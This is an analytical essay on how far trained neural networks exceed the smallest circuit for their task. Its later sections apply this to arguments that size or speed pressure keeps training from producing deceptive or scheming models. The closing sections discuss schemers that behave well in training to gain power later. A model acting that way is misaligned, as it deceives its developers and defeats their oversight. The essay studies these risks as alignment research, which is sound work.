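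These measurements give an upper bound on the compression gap. A network with P weights of 16 bits each occupies 16·P bits. If it stores 2 bits of random facts per weight, any network that reproduces the same facts needs about 2·P bits, so the gap in bits is at most a factor of 8. At 3.6 bits per weight, the bound would be 4.4. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that rounding the weights to 8 bits after training lost almost nothing, so the gap for their full networks is between 2 and 8. Rounding to 4 bits reduced the stored knowledge to 0.7 bits per weight, but they did not retrain the rounded networks, so 4 bits might still be enough.

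The ceiling applies to parameters only if their precision is fixed. Adler and Shavit mention a result in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) under which the number of parameters needs to grow only as the square root of the amount stored, while the number of bits still grows in proportion to that amount. Roughly, a thousand parameters with a thousand bits each could store as much as a million one-bit parameters. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) therefore considers both how many parameters transformers need for memorization and how many bits each parameter needs.

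### Networks with room to spare

A network that stores less than its capacity can have a much larger gap. Suppose a network with 500 million 16-bit weights learns the biographies of only 100,000 people. The facts contain about 5.8 million bits and the weights take up 8 billion, so the gap could be up to about 1,400 based on counting bits alone. Allen-Zhu and Li found that networks learned nearly everything if they had at least one parameter for every 1.8 bits of facts. About 3.2 million parameters would therefore be enough, so the large network has at least 150 times as many as it needs.

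A network can also be full of information that the task doesn't require. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored 20 times fewer useful facts after 100 exposures. Counting only those facts raises the ceiling on the gap from 16 to about 320. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced the shortfall from a factor of 20 to 2, so the networks had room for many more useful facts than they stored in ordinary training on the mixed text.

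### Operations and overfitting

Lower bounds can come from computation as well as from stored facts. Networks appear to represent more features (properties of the input, such as whether a text is in French) than they have units, by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. This is called superposition. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units, so even a small layer can represent a very large number of features. Adler and Shavit prove the first lower bounds on the parameters and units a network needs to compute with features in this form. According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), they find an exponential gap between the number of features a layer can store and the number of computations a network of the same size can do.

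A counting argument shows why there has to be such a gap. Suppose a network has 1,000 input features and must output, for each of 1,000 chosen pairs, whether both features are present. There are 499,500 possible pairs, so it takes about 19 bits to specify one and about 19,000 to specify all 1,000. For most choices of pairs, the network therefore needs around 1,200 16-bit parameters, however it represents the features. Superposition can reduce the number of units, but the weights still have to specify which operations to perform.

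Overfitting also limits how small a network can be made. A network overfits when it does much better on its training examples than on new ones, which means it has retained information about those particular examples. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, turn this into a lower bound. Their argument draws examples in pairs and flips a coin to decide which of each pair goes into the training set. If the network is right more often on the training examples, its answers reveal something about the coin flips, so it must contain that information.

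For a network that makes no errors in training, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.76 bits per training example if the network gets 90% of new examples wrong, and 0.05 bits if it gets 10% wrong. For 40,000 training images, the bounds are about 30,000 and 2,000 bits. Both are very low, and they apply to the average over possible training sets. When the labels are random, direct counting gives a higher bound. A choice among ten classes carries 3.3 bits, so memorizing 40,000 random labels takes about 133,000 bits.

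Zhou and colleagues tested the effect by training a 56-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with different fractions of the labels randomized. The network learned all the training labels every time. Even when all the labels were random, they could delete half of its weights with almost no loss of training accuracy, so memorizing the labels did not require all the weights. When they deleted more than half, accuracy fell faster the more labels were random.

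### Tasks with large and small gaps

When a short rule solves the task, the rule's information content puts almost no limit on the gap between a trained network's size and the minimum. The rule of the Game of Life gives one of two outcomes for each of 18 combinations of a cell's state and its number of live neighbors, so 18 bits are enough to distinguish it from every other rule of this kind. Even the 25-parameter hand-set network takes up 800 bits at 32 bits per weight. The rule doesn't get longer when someone trains a bigger network on it, so the gap can keep growing with the network. The same is true of addition and of smooth functions with few inputs.

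Tasks that require many unrelated facts leave much less room for compression. Li cites an estimate that memorizing all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters with 100 passes through the data. Better training could lower that number, but only until the weights hold as much information as they can. This limit is consistent with Li's finding that new models of a given size recall no more obscure facts than old ones.

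Predicting text involves both rules and facts, and nobody has measured how much information a large language model holds. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, more than Allen-Zhu and Li estimate for all of English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. If LLaMA-2-7B were that full, its gap in bits would be at most a factor of 8. Half its weights can be deleted with almost no loss, so the gap is at least a factor of 1.8. The upper limit of 8 would hold only if equal performance included recalling every stored fact. A smaller network could match the model on a test of common knowledge without storing most of its other facts. Deleting 95% of the weights leaves 7.6 billion bits, including the mask, so a full model would lose almost half of what it had stored, however good the pruning method.

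## Experiments on whether training favors small networks

Compressing a finished network doesn't show whether training favors small networks. That can be tested by checking what gradient descent would do if it were a size minimizer, a procedure that returns the smallest network that fits the data, or nearly the smallest. Because the architecture is fixed, it would have to reduce the effective size, meaning the size of the part of the network that affects the output. It would reach the same effective size whether a layer started with 100 units or 10,000. After the loss stopped falling, it would keep removing whatever the network didn't need. Adding an explicit penalty on size would change nothing, because the network would already be as small as possible.

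Researchers have tested each of these predictions, mostly in small networks. The results depend a good deal on the definition of size. Several forces in training simplify networks by reducing the magnitude of the weights, the rank of the matrices or the number of distinct units, but none of them directly reduces the number of operations.

### What weight decay and noise make smaller

The best-known of these forces is weight decay, which in its standard form adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. In the earlier example of a network whose two weights must add up to 2, the sum of squares is 2 when both weights are 1, and 4 when one weight is 2 and the other is 0. Weight decay therefore pushes this network toward using both weights although one would be enough, so keeping weights small can conflict with using few of them.

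The arithmetic is different for a unit with both an input weight and an output weight. Suppose a unit computes a·ReLU(wx) and a·w must equal 1. The penalty a² + w² is lowest when a and w are both 1, where it equals 2. Two identical units that each supply half the output have a penalty of 1 each, for the same total of 2, so weight decay penalizes one unit and two copies of it equally. But if two units have output weights of the same sign, are active on the same examples, and have input weights that point in different directions, giving them a single shared direction can produce the same output on those examples at a lower penalty. Weight decay therefore tends to align such units, but it doesn't remove the resulting copies.

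Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, prove a general version of this for networks with one hidden layer, trained with weight decay and a little added noise. In the limit of infinite width, long training and vanishing noise, the units' input weights collapse onto at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a hyperplane can divide the training inputs into two groups. This bound doesn't depend on the width, as one would expect if training minimized size. But P can exceed 10²³ for just 1,000 examples with ten inputs each, so the theorem still permits an enormous network. The collapse can go much further than the bound requires. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay Requires Both Large Overparametrization* (2025) counted the distinct directions among units with positive output weights in small ReLU networks trained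 with weight decay, and the number fell to one during training.

Weight decay can also lower the rank of a matrix. In *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Park and colleagues (2022) studied tasks in which the correct output depends on only a few directions of the input. They proved that the first layer's weights converge to those directions, because fitting the data does not sustain weights along the others and weight decay shrinks them toward zero. With 100 inputs, 1,000 units and one relevant direction, the first-layer matrix approaches rank 1, so 1,100 numbers can replace its 100,000 weights. However, all 1,000 units may still be in use, and the proof assumes normally distributed inputs.

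Each training step normally uses a small random batch of examples, so the gradient is a noisy estimate. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) shows that this noise can remove or merge units. If all the weights into and out of a unit are zero, and the activation function outputs zero for an input of zero, no example gives the unit any gradient, so its weights stay at zero. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. Training can approach either of these states, and it cannot leave one that it reaches exactly.

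What draws training toward them is that the noise weakens in proportion to the distance. Suppose that each step multiplies a unit's distance from zero by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average distance stays the same, but one step of each kind leaves only 0.75 of the original. After 100 steps the typical distance has shrunk by a factor of about 1.8 million. In one dimension, Chen and colleagues find that the state attracts training if

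L″ + ½·D″ > 0

where L″ is the curvature of the loss at that state and D″ measures how quickly the noise grows with distance from it. A higher learning rate makes D″ larger. The condition can hold even when L″ is negative, meaning that the loss would fall if the unit moved away from zero. Noise can therefore remove units that would have been useful, which a procedure that minimized size at equal performance would not do.

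Chen and colleagues found large clusters of nearly identical units in two image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent units. In VGG-16, the share of units that were independent dropped sharply at the layer where the number of units (channels, in an image network) doubles from 256 to 512, so some of the added units were copies.

### Starting from different widths

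The most direct measurement of effective size comes from Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. Their networks learned to add two numbers from 0 to 30 and give the remainder after division by 31. If aⱼ is the magnitude of the weights leading out of unit j, the effective number of units in a layer is

(a₁ + … + aₙ)² / (a₁² + … + aₙ²)

Four units with magnitudes 1, 1, 0 and 0 count as 2, and two units with magnitudes 3 and 1 count as 1.6.

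After training with Adam and weight decay, a first layer of 256 units had an effective size of 154, and one of 2,048 units had an effective size of 332. Both networks got 99.8% of the test sums right. Making the layer eight times as wide made its effective size about 2.2 times as large. The effective size would have stayed constant if training minimized it, and might have grown eightfold if training favored neither small nor large networks.

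Sager and colleagues also pruned these networks. They could remove 191 units from the narrower one, one at a time, before accuracy fell below 90%, which left 65. They could prune the wider one to between 33 and 98 units at 95% accuracy. The smallest working part was therefore about the same size at both widths, even though the wider network used more units before pruning. Much of the wider network's additional effective size was apparently redundancy rather than a more complicated solution.

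Sager and colleagues then changed the training rule so that every unit in the layer received a gradient of the same magnitude, without changing its direction. The effective size rose from 154 to 254 in the narrower network and from 332 to 2,046 in the wider one. The wider network's accuracy stayed at 99.8%, while the narrower one's fell to 97.6%. Under either rule, the networks represent numbers as angles on a circle and add the angles. So one step in the update rule can cause a sixfold difference in effective size between two networks that use the same algorithm and fit the same data equally well.

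In these experiments a unit fell out of use when its gradient was small compared with the weight decay, so the shrinkage did not come from the loss on the data. It also depended on how the optimizer applies weight decay. The version of Adam in the main experiments adds the decay to the gradient before rescaling both, while AdamW, the usual choice for language models, applies the decay separately. In a language model with 30 million parameters, the first version left 24% of the units in the feedforward layers nearly unused, and AdamW left 0.9%. Standard language model training therefore seems to shrink networks only slightly in this way.

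Extra width can be useful, which complicates the test. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) finds that if a network is wide enough, random subsets of the units in its last layer behave like nearly independent copies of one representation. The copies resemble separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Averaging ten estimates with independent errors cuts the variance of the error to a tenth, so a network with several copies may predict better than a network with only one. Some of the copies may therefore be necessary to reach a given loss.

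For language models, nobody seems to have measured effective size across widths at equal loss. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) comes closest. It compares the circuits that five Pythia models use for one task. The share of the model's internal connections that belong to the circuit falls from about 30% in the model with 70 million parameters to about 3% in the one with 1.4 billion. But the larger model has many more connections, so its circuit could still contain more of them. It is also much better at the task, which the smallest model gets right only 30% to 67% of the time.

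### What training sheds after it has fitted the data

In a phenomenon called grokking, a network first gets every training example right while failing on new ones, and then, much later, learns to generalize. It looks as if training discards a memorized solution in favor of a simpler one. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain it with the loss that training minimizes:

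total loss = prediction loss + α·½·(sum of squared weights)

Once a network gets every training answer right, it can still lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident, that is, by producing larger logits for the correct answers. This normally takes larger weights, which the second term penalizes. A solution that produces large logits from small weights, which Varma and colleagues call efficient, therefore has an advantage over one that needs larger weights to be equally confident.

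A lookup table has to store every example, so its weights must grow with the training set. A general rule for addition covers new examples without larger weights. Suppose that memorizing takes 0.02 units of squared weight per example and the rule takes 40 units in total. The table then needs less squared weight below 2,000 examples, and the rule needs less above that. If the table is also faster to learn, a network trained on 5,000 examples will memorize first and then slowly shift to the rule as weight decay shrinks the table's weights.

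Varma and colleagues tested this theory on small transformers that added numbers modulo 113. Networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorize, needed larger weights to produce the same logits as the number of examples grew, while networks that had learned the rule did not. The theory also predicted a previously unreported effect, which they call ungrokking. When they took a network that had learned the rule and trained it further on a small enough subset of the data, its test accuracy collapsed. The collapse set in sharply below a certain number of examples, which was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried. With training sets near that size, at least 6 of 200 runs ended with middling accuracy, as one would expect if memorizing and learning the rule were evenly matched.

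This is probably the best evidence that training can replace a working solution with a simpler one. But the pressure is to reduce the sum of squared weights. In ungrokking, the same pressure replaces a general rule with a table, because the table needs smaller weights when there are few examples. The explanation is also incomplete, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge, because grokking can happen without weight decay, although more slowly.

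When the 256-unit layer in Sager and colleagues' experiments first fitted the training data, nearly all its units took part equally, giving it an effective size above 99% of the layer. By the time test accuracy reached 95%, the effective size had fallen to between 59% and 67%. It hardly changed afterward, even in runs of 200,000 passes through the data, although pruning could still remove three quarters of the units. Training reduced the layer's effective size after fitting the data, as a size minimizer would, but it stopped well short of the smallest network that works.

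The loss also didn't keep the network at the smaller size. When Sager and colleagues switched a trained network to equal gradients, its effective size rose from 60% to more than 95% of the layer within 300 passes, and test accuracy stayed above 98%.

About 84 of the original network's 256 units ended up nearly unused. When Sager and colleagues retrained the network on subtraction, it reached 90% accuracy in 640 passes, compared with 1,410 for a new network. Deleting the nearly unused units before retraining didn't affect addition, but the network then needed 1,204 passes to learn subtraction. Nearly unused units can therefore become useful when the training task changes.

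### Adding a size penalty

If ordinary training already minimized a network's size, training under an explicit size limit would not produce a smaller network with the same loss. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers under such a limit, although their aim was to make networks easier to understand. They trained the models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end.

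They then looked for the part of each model that performs a simple task, such as deciding whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each of 20 tasks, they trained a mask that removed as many units and channels as possible while keeping the loss on the task below a target. They froze the removed parts at their average values instead of setting them to zero. The remaining parts form a circuit, whose size is the number of nonzero weights connecting them. The circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model with the same loss on general Python code. One circuit for the quotation mark task has nine connections.

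The small circuits require a large network around them. A model with a million nonzero weights at this sparsity has a billion positions where a weight could be. By the formula for the size of a mask, recording the positions takes about 11 bits per nonzero weight, on top of 16 bits for the weight itself. When Gao and colleagues kept the number of nonzero weights fixed and enlarged the model, its loss fell and its circuits shrank. When they made a model of fixed total size sparser, its circuits also shrank, but its loss rose. A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense one of similar ability.

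The factor of 16 also doesn't measure how far the whole model could be compressed. Suppose a dense model performs 20 tasks with the same 1,600 connections, while a sparse model uses 100 separate connections for each task. Each circuit is 16 times smaller in the sparse model, but the sparse model uses 2,000 connections in total, compared with 1,600 in the dense one. Sharing connections between tasks can make the network smaller even though it makes each circuit larger. So the experiment counts against the idea that training finds the smallest circuit for each task, but it doesn't rule out that training finds a small network for all the tasks together.

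An appendix to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* adds that training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the pruned circuits larger. The circuits may have been larger simply because the networks had learned more, which may also be why the Pythia models became harder to compress during training.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, applied pressure toward smaller size to models that were already trained. The method treats a language model as a graph whose edges carry signals between attention heads and other components. It cuts the edges least important to one behavior, replacing their signals with those from a similar prompt that has a different answer. Then it trains a small low-rank correction to the weights so that the remaining edges reproduce the original model's output. It undoes any cut that lowers accuracy by more than five percentage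 points or raises perplexity on other text by more than 5%.

The experiments covered four behaviors in eight models. One behavior was completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. In 30 of the 32 combinations of behavior and model, the circuits were smaller than the best that an established search method found in the unchanged model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Running the same cutting procedure without changing the weights gave circuits 7.4 times as large on average, so the reduction came from the training rather than a better search. The reduction ranged from a factor of 2.7 for completing the documentation of Python functions to 18.2 for continuing repeated sequences.

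Senthil Kumar tested every subset of the edges in 19 of the small circuits and found that 11 of these circuits contained no smaller circuit that worked. These 11 are rare examples of a proven minimum, though only among subsets of those edges with those weights. The edge count also leaves out the computation inside each component, and the retraining may have moved some of it there. Still, modest changes to the weights made much smaller circuits possible at nearly equal performance, and ordinary training had not produced them. The spectral weight decay of Andriianov and colleagues lowers rank and raises the loss only slightly, which is further evidence that a more direct penalty leads to simpler solutions than the standard one.

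### Whether training keeps a compact solution

Even if training fails to find a small solution, it might keep one that it starts from. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and predict the next one. Each network started as a compact, exact solution to its task, usually one built by hand or found in earlier work. One task was to predict strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's.

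Their alternative to weight decay is to minimize the description length

|H| + |D:H|

where |H| is the number of bits needed to write down the network, and |D:H| is the number of bits needed to write down the data with the help of the network's predictions. The second term is the ordinary loss. The first counts units, connections and the complexity of each weight, written as a fraction. A weight of 0.1 is 1/10 and takes few bits. A weight of 0.02234 is smaller but takes more, because it is 1,117/50,000.

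Gradient descent can't minimize |H|, because the number of bits doesn't change smoothly with the weights. Abudy and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to many copies of a network and keeps the best. With description length as the objective, the algorithm kept the compact solutions or shrank them. When it could change only the weights, a network for nested sums went from 967 bits to 635 with the same test loss. Under a penalty on squared weights (L2), the same network grew to 1,553 bits and its test loss rose by about 5%. With a penalty on the weights' absolute values (L1), it grew to 1,420 bits.

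They also ran gradient descent from the exact solutions on three of the tasks, with either the standard penalties or none. The table shows the approximate number of bits in the weights before and after training and, in brackets, how far the test loss exceeded the best possible value.

| Task | Before training | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 274 (0.1%) | 5,524 (0.2%) | 5,854 (0.5%) | 5,610 (0.3%) |
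| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 599 (0.0%) | 20,043 (0.1%) | 20,541 (0.9%) | 19,909 (2.1%) |
| Balanced parentheses | 148 (0.8%) | 4,876 (1.0%) | 5,138 (5.0%) | 4,874 (4.4%) |

The description of the weights became 20 to 35 times as long in every case. Most of this increase probably reflects added precision rather than new machinery, because the architecture was fixed and gradient descent turns simple fractions into long decimals. Rounding might undo much of it. The test losses are stronger evidence that even a network that starts at a compact, exact solution doesn't stay there under ordinary training. Networks trained without a penalty moved away from the exact solution because they could fit accidents of the training sample slightly better, while those trained with a penalty did so because the solution's weights were larger than the penalty favors.

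*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that there are description-length objectives for transformers that would achieve the best possible compression of any dataset, up to a constant, as the available resources grow. These objectives are still difficult to optimize effectively, so they are not yet practical for large models.

### Building on partial solutions

If training doesn't minimize size, it may instead build on whatever partial solution lowers the loss first, according to *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, an essay from a 2023 research program on AI alignment. On this account, gradient descent would rarely go back and replace a working patchwork of partial solutions with something more elegant.

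A rough calculation shows how this could favor larger solutions. Suppose a mechanism works only if all its parameters are right, and a random guess has a one-in-ten chance of getting each one right. A single mechanism with 20 parameters that does nothing until it is complete would take about 10²⁰ tries to find. Two mechanisms with 12 parameters each, which both lower the loss on their own, would take about 2 × 10¹² tries in total. The second solution has four more parameters but is 50 million times easier to find. Gradient descent doesn't guess at random, but it also needs a signal from partial progress.

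The essay also tests a related prediction, that networks will learn several solutions to a problem when one might do. The training images combined handwritten digits with background patterns, so that either the digit or the pattern was enough to determine the label. The network learned to use both, at similar rates. The essay also points out that small networks trained on modular addition develop several parallel circuits, each using a different frequency.

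This is weaker evidence against size minimization than it may seem, because the second solution wasn't redundant. In the essay's example, each of two methods determines the answer in 90% of cases and guesses among ten labels in the rest, for an average loss of 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23. If their failures are independent, a network that combines them guesses in only 1% of cases, which reduces the loss to 0.023. A size minimizer that had to reach the lower loss might need both methods too.

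The order in which circuits form only partly fits the greedy account. In the modular addition network they appeared one after another, but often two or three formed at almost the same time, which is unlikely in a purely one-at-a-time search. Grokking is a more serious exception, because the network replaces the first solution that worked. Varma and colleagues suggest that in runs with several plateaus in test accuracy, the network may be replacing one general circuit with another that is slower to learn but needs smaller weights. If so, training can replace even general circuits that formed early, provided the change lowers the total loss, including the penalty on weights.

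## What the gap implies for arguments that treat training as a search for small circuits

Some arguments in AI safety treat small size as a guarantee of good behavior. They have roughly this form:

1. Training finds the smallest circuit that performs the task, or nearly the smallest.
2. The smallest circuit has no room for a certain unwanted computation, such as planning to deceive the developers.
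3. Trained models therefore lack that computation.

Such an argument would be valuable if it worked. A model that behaves well in training only so that it can pursue its own goals later can look just like a model with no such plan, so developers would like a way to rule out such a plan without relying on the model's behavior. The compression results bear on step 1.

### Christiano's question

Step 2 goes back to a problem that Paul Christiano posed in *Open question* in 2018. A search for an algorithm that has made good predictions so far might find what he calls a daemon, a reasoner with its own goals that predicts well only because good predictors get selected. When conditions change, it may start using its predictions for its own ends. Christiano's intuition is that the smallest circuit for a task can't be a daemon, because a daemon has to work out whether predicting well serves its goals.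 During training the answer is always yes, so a circuit that predicts without this reasoning would do the same job with fewer operations.

It is hard to prove that the smallest circuit for a task contains no daemon. The obvious strategy is to show that any circuit with a daemon can be turned into a smaller one without it, but this may fail because the daemon's reasoning could be so scrambled together with the useful computation that no efficient procedure can separate them. Some tasks also require a reasoner. One commenter's example is a circuit that simulates any computer program it receives as input. Even the smallest such circuit will simulate a daemon if given a program for one.

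Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, later argued against step 2 using a more natural construction. Suppose a task is so varied that the smallest circuit has to learn, by searching for a model that fits the examples in its input and then running it. The circuit is minimal, but the model it finds needn't be, because the quickest search doesn't necessarily look for the smallest model. If the search finds a deceptive model, the minimal circuit behaves deceptively. In a comment on *Open question*, Christiano called this a reasonably convincing negative answer. He still had some hope for penalties on computation, if the inner search applied them too.

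A similar argument relies on a speed prior, a preference for computations that take less time. The hope is that this preference would keep training from producing schemers, models that behave well in training as a way to gain power later. In a 2023 report on scheming, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the extra reasoning a schemer has to do to work out that good behavior serves its goals and to keep checking whether it is time to stop behaving well. If this reasoning takes time and training finds the fastest computation that performs the task, training won't produce a schemer. The argument has the same first step as the earlier one, with running time in place of size.

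### The case that training finds small circuits

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger contrasted two pictures of training. In one, the result depends on the path a particular run takes. In the other, which he called low path dependence, every run ends at essentially the same model, the simplest one that fits the data. He leaned slightly toward the second picture, partly because Mingard and colleagues had found that gradient descent arrives at a given function about as often as repeatedly drawing random weights and keeping only those that fit the data.

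That result supports a bias toward simple functions, but drawing a function at random under such a bias is not the same as choosing the simplest one. Suppose each additional bit of complexity makes a function half as likely. A network with one particular 20-bit addition is then about a million times less likely than the same network without it. But there are about a million different 20-bit additions, and if they all leave the loss unchanged, getting one of them is about as likely as getting none. A strong bias toward simplicity can therefore make each particular addition improbable while leaving it quite likely that the network contains some addition.

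The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) defends a broader version of step 1, in which deep learning works because it searches for simple programs that explain the data. It presents this as a hypothesis and acknowledges that the evidence doesn't show a consistent bias toward simplicity. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) says that narrow networks are closely related to short programs but not quite equivalent to them. It cites a mathematical result by Arthur Jacot as another possible mechanism.

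Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, argues that networks carry out a kind of Occam's razor for computations. He studies residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to what the previous layer produced. A simplified version of his complexity measure is

R = Σᵢ |θᵢ|·‖∂f/∂θᵢ‖

where θᵢ is a weight and the second factor measures how strongly the network's output responds to that weight on typical inputs. When R is small, one can delete weights at random, enlarging the survivors to compensate, until only about R²/ε² connections remain, and the output will be off by only about ε. If R is 100 and ε is 0.1, a million connections are enough, however large the network was to begin with. (The actual proofs need a more complicated measure.) Jacot also shows the converse, that a small circuit for a suitably smooth function can be turned into a network with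 a low value of this measure. Minimizing the measure is therefore a way of looking for small circuits.

Jacot can guarantee only a circuit whose size is at most roughly the square of the smallest one's, because translating a circuit into a network and back can square its size in the worst case. If the smallest circuit has a million operations, the guaranteed one could have about a trillion. He suspects that the worst case arises only for functions whose intermediate steps are very irregular, and for some smoother classes he gets much closer to the smallest possible size.

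The bigger problem for step 1 is that the theorem is about minimizing the measure and doesn't show that gradient descent does this. In future work, Jacot hopes to find a similar measure for which he can prove that gradient descent reaches an approximate solution. Standard weight decay penalizes a different quantity, the squares of the weights. No known algorithm for finding the smallest circuit exactly is much better than brute force, so it would be very surprising if ordinary training did it as a side effect.

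### What a factor of g leaves open

Suppose, then, that training is guaranteed only to end up within some factor g of the minimum. Let S(min) be the size of the smallest circuit for the task, and suppose that the unwanted computation would add c operations to it. The argument excludes the enlarged circuit only if it is too big for training to have found:

S(min) + c > g·S(min), which means c > (g − 1)·S(min)

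If g is 2, the argument rules out the unwanted computation only if it is larger than the entire circuit for the task. It does not rule out a computation that adds 5% or even 50% to the circuit's size. To rule out any addition above 5%, we would need to know that g is at most 1.05.

Step 2 can't make up the difference, because it is a claim about the smallest circuit. The word "nearly" in step 1 also allows the smallest circuit combined with anything else no larger than itself, since the combination is at most twice the minimum size.

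Every successful compression gives a lower bound on g. Huang and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-2-7B while keeping the loss almost the same, so g is at least 2 for that network, counted in weights. It should be similar counted in operations, since each deleted weight removes a multiplication. Better compression methods can only raise this bound. An upper bound on g would require a useful lower bound on S(min), which nobody has for a language model.

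A small percentage of a large network can also leave a lot of room in absolute terms. Five percent of a network with 7 billion weights is 350 million, almost three times as many as in OPT-125M, a working language model.

The gap removes one reason to be confident that nothing unwanted is in a trained model, but it does not suggest that anything unwanted is there. The removable half of LLaMA-2-7B could consist entirely of duplicates and leftovers from early training.

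### Size and running time are fixed before training

One could also object that step 1 misdescribes training. The essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) contrasts gradient descent with human programmers, who tend to write short programs because their time is worth more than the computer's. Gradient descent instead looks for the weights that give the best results within fixed limits on computation and memory. The essay's example allows 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory. Saving an operation doesn't help unless that operation can be put to better use.

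Training an ordinary transformer doesn't seem to minimize its size or its running time, since neither goes down during training. Developers choose the number of layers and units in advance. The network then performs the same multiplications for a given text whatever its weights are, so learning a simpler method doesn't make it faster.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering are a partial exception, because the length of that text can vary and developers can penalize greater length. Carlsmith mentions time pressure and limits on computation among the ways to put scheming at a greater disadvantage. But a length penalty shortens the text only where it outweighs the benefit of longer reasoning, and the shortest sufficient reasoning is no easier to identify than the smallest sufficient network.

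Developers might try to make step 1 true by penalizing size or computation much more heavily. *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment*, a summary of Hubinger's argument, says this is unlikely to be viable because the resulting models couldn't compete. OpenAI's sparse transformers illustrate the problem, since they took far more computation than dense models of similar ability. Even a heavy penalty would only bring g closer to 1, and without a lower bound on S(min) we couldn't tell how close.

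A defender of these arguments can still claim that the computation inside the network is small, whatever the network's size. Most of the replies worth considering try to build on this claim.

### Can the argument survive?

Training might penalize extra computation without minimizing it. Carlsmith gives a version of this argument in *Simplicity arguments for scheming* and finds it the most compelling reason to think that simplicity matters. A simpler algorithm leaves more parameters free for other purposes, and a network that uses them well will perform better. Adding extra computation would then make a network perform worse than it could, even if the network were far from minimal size.

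The Chinchilla scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much the loss rises when a circuit uses more parameters than it needs. If 5% of Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters contributed nothing to its predictions, its loss would be about 0.0015 nats per token higher, under either the published constants or the 2024 refit. That is less than a tenth of the 0.02-nat difference in loss between LLaMA-2-7B and its half-size version. The increase would be even smaller if the extra computation used redundant weights and displaced nothing useful. Gradient descent could respond to such a small difference over a long training run, but only if a series of small changes leads from the larger circuit to the smaller one and lowers the loss along the way.

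Carlsmith calls the looseness of training "slack", and thinks that efficiency differences of this sort could easily be outweighed by other influences, such as how early the developers stop training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) similarly treats simplicity and speed as two influences among several, since developers don't optimize their models arbitrarily hard. The experiments on training itself also found that it pushes toward smaller solutions but stops well short of the minimum. So I think "pressure at the margin" is a fair description, but it supports a weaker conclusion. A trained model could still contain the unwanted computation, though this is somewhat less likely than it would be without the pressure, by an amount nobody has measured.

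Another reply is that redundant weights are not necessarily available for a new function. In the earlier example, where the network w₁x + w₂x should output 2x, training could reuse w₂ for a new function only if it raised w₁ to 2 at the same time.

This makes the room harder to use but doesn't remove it. Retraining after pruning consists of this sort of adjustment, and Sager and colleagues found that nearly unused units helped a network learn a second task. The obstacle to a new function is that gradient descent will build it only if it lowers the loss or comes along with something that does. That obstacle would exist in a network of any size, so it does not depend on whether training finds small circuits.

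The gap might also shrink as methods improve, but an argument from size needs g to be very close to 1. Reducing g from 4 to 1.5 would still leave room for extra circuitry half as large as the minimal circuit. Developers now train small models for much longer, which should leave less of their capacity unused, and a better activation function removed most of the measured gap for one step of the Game of Life. But even that improved network was about twice as large as necessary, and researchers could tell only because the task is simple enough to solve by hand.

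Finally, the compressed network may not be equivalent to the original. It matches the original on the inputs tested but could differ on others. Pruned models lose some knowledge and reasoning ability, which makes this a serious reason to distrust the larger compression ratios.

This defense undermines the argument, though. Suppose a network adds numbers correctly except when the first number is one particular 20-digit number, which never appears in training. If the task is to do well on the training distribution, a smaller network without the exception is equally good, and the gap remains. If the task is to match the network on every possible input, the gap may disappear, but the smallest circuit must also reproduce the exception. Step 2 then fails, because the unwanted behavior is part of the task. Since step 2 requires the looser standard of doing well on the training distribution, the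 gap has to be measured by that standard too.

### Scheming as the most compact solution

Other writers start from a similar premise and reach the opposite conclusion. *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment* summarizes Hubinger's view that deceptive models are slower than genuinely aligned ones but simpler, so a bias toward simplicity favors them. As Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning, many different goals can motivate scheming, so training can select the simplest of them, while an aligned model must have the specific goal its developers intended. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) similarly argues that a misaligned shortcut that gets most training examples right may take fewer effective parameters to represent than human values, which involve many special cases and fine distinctions.

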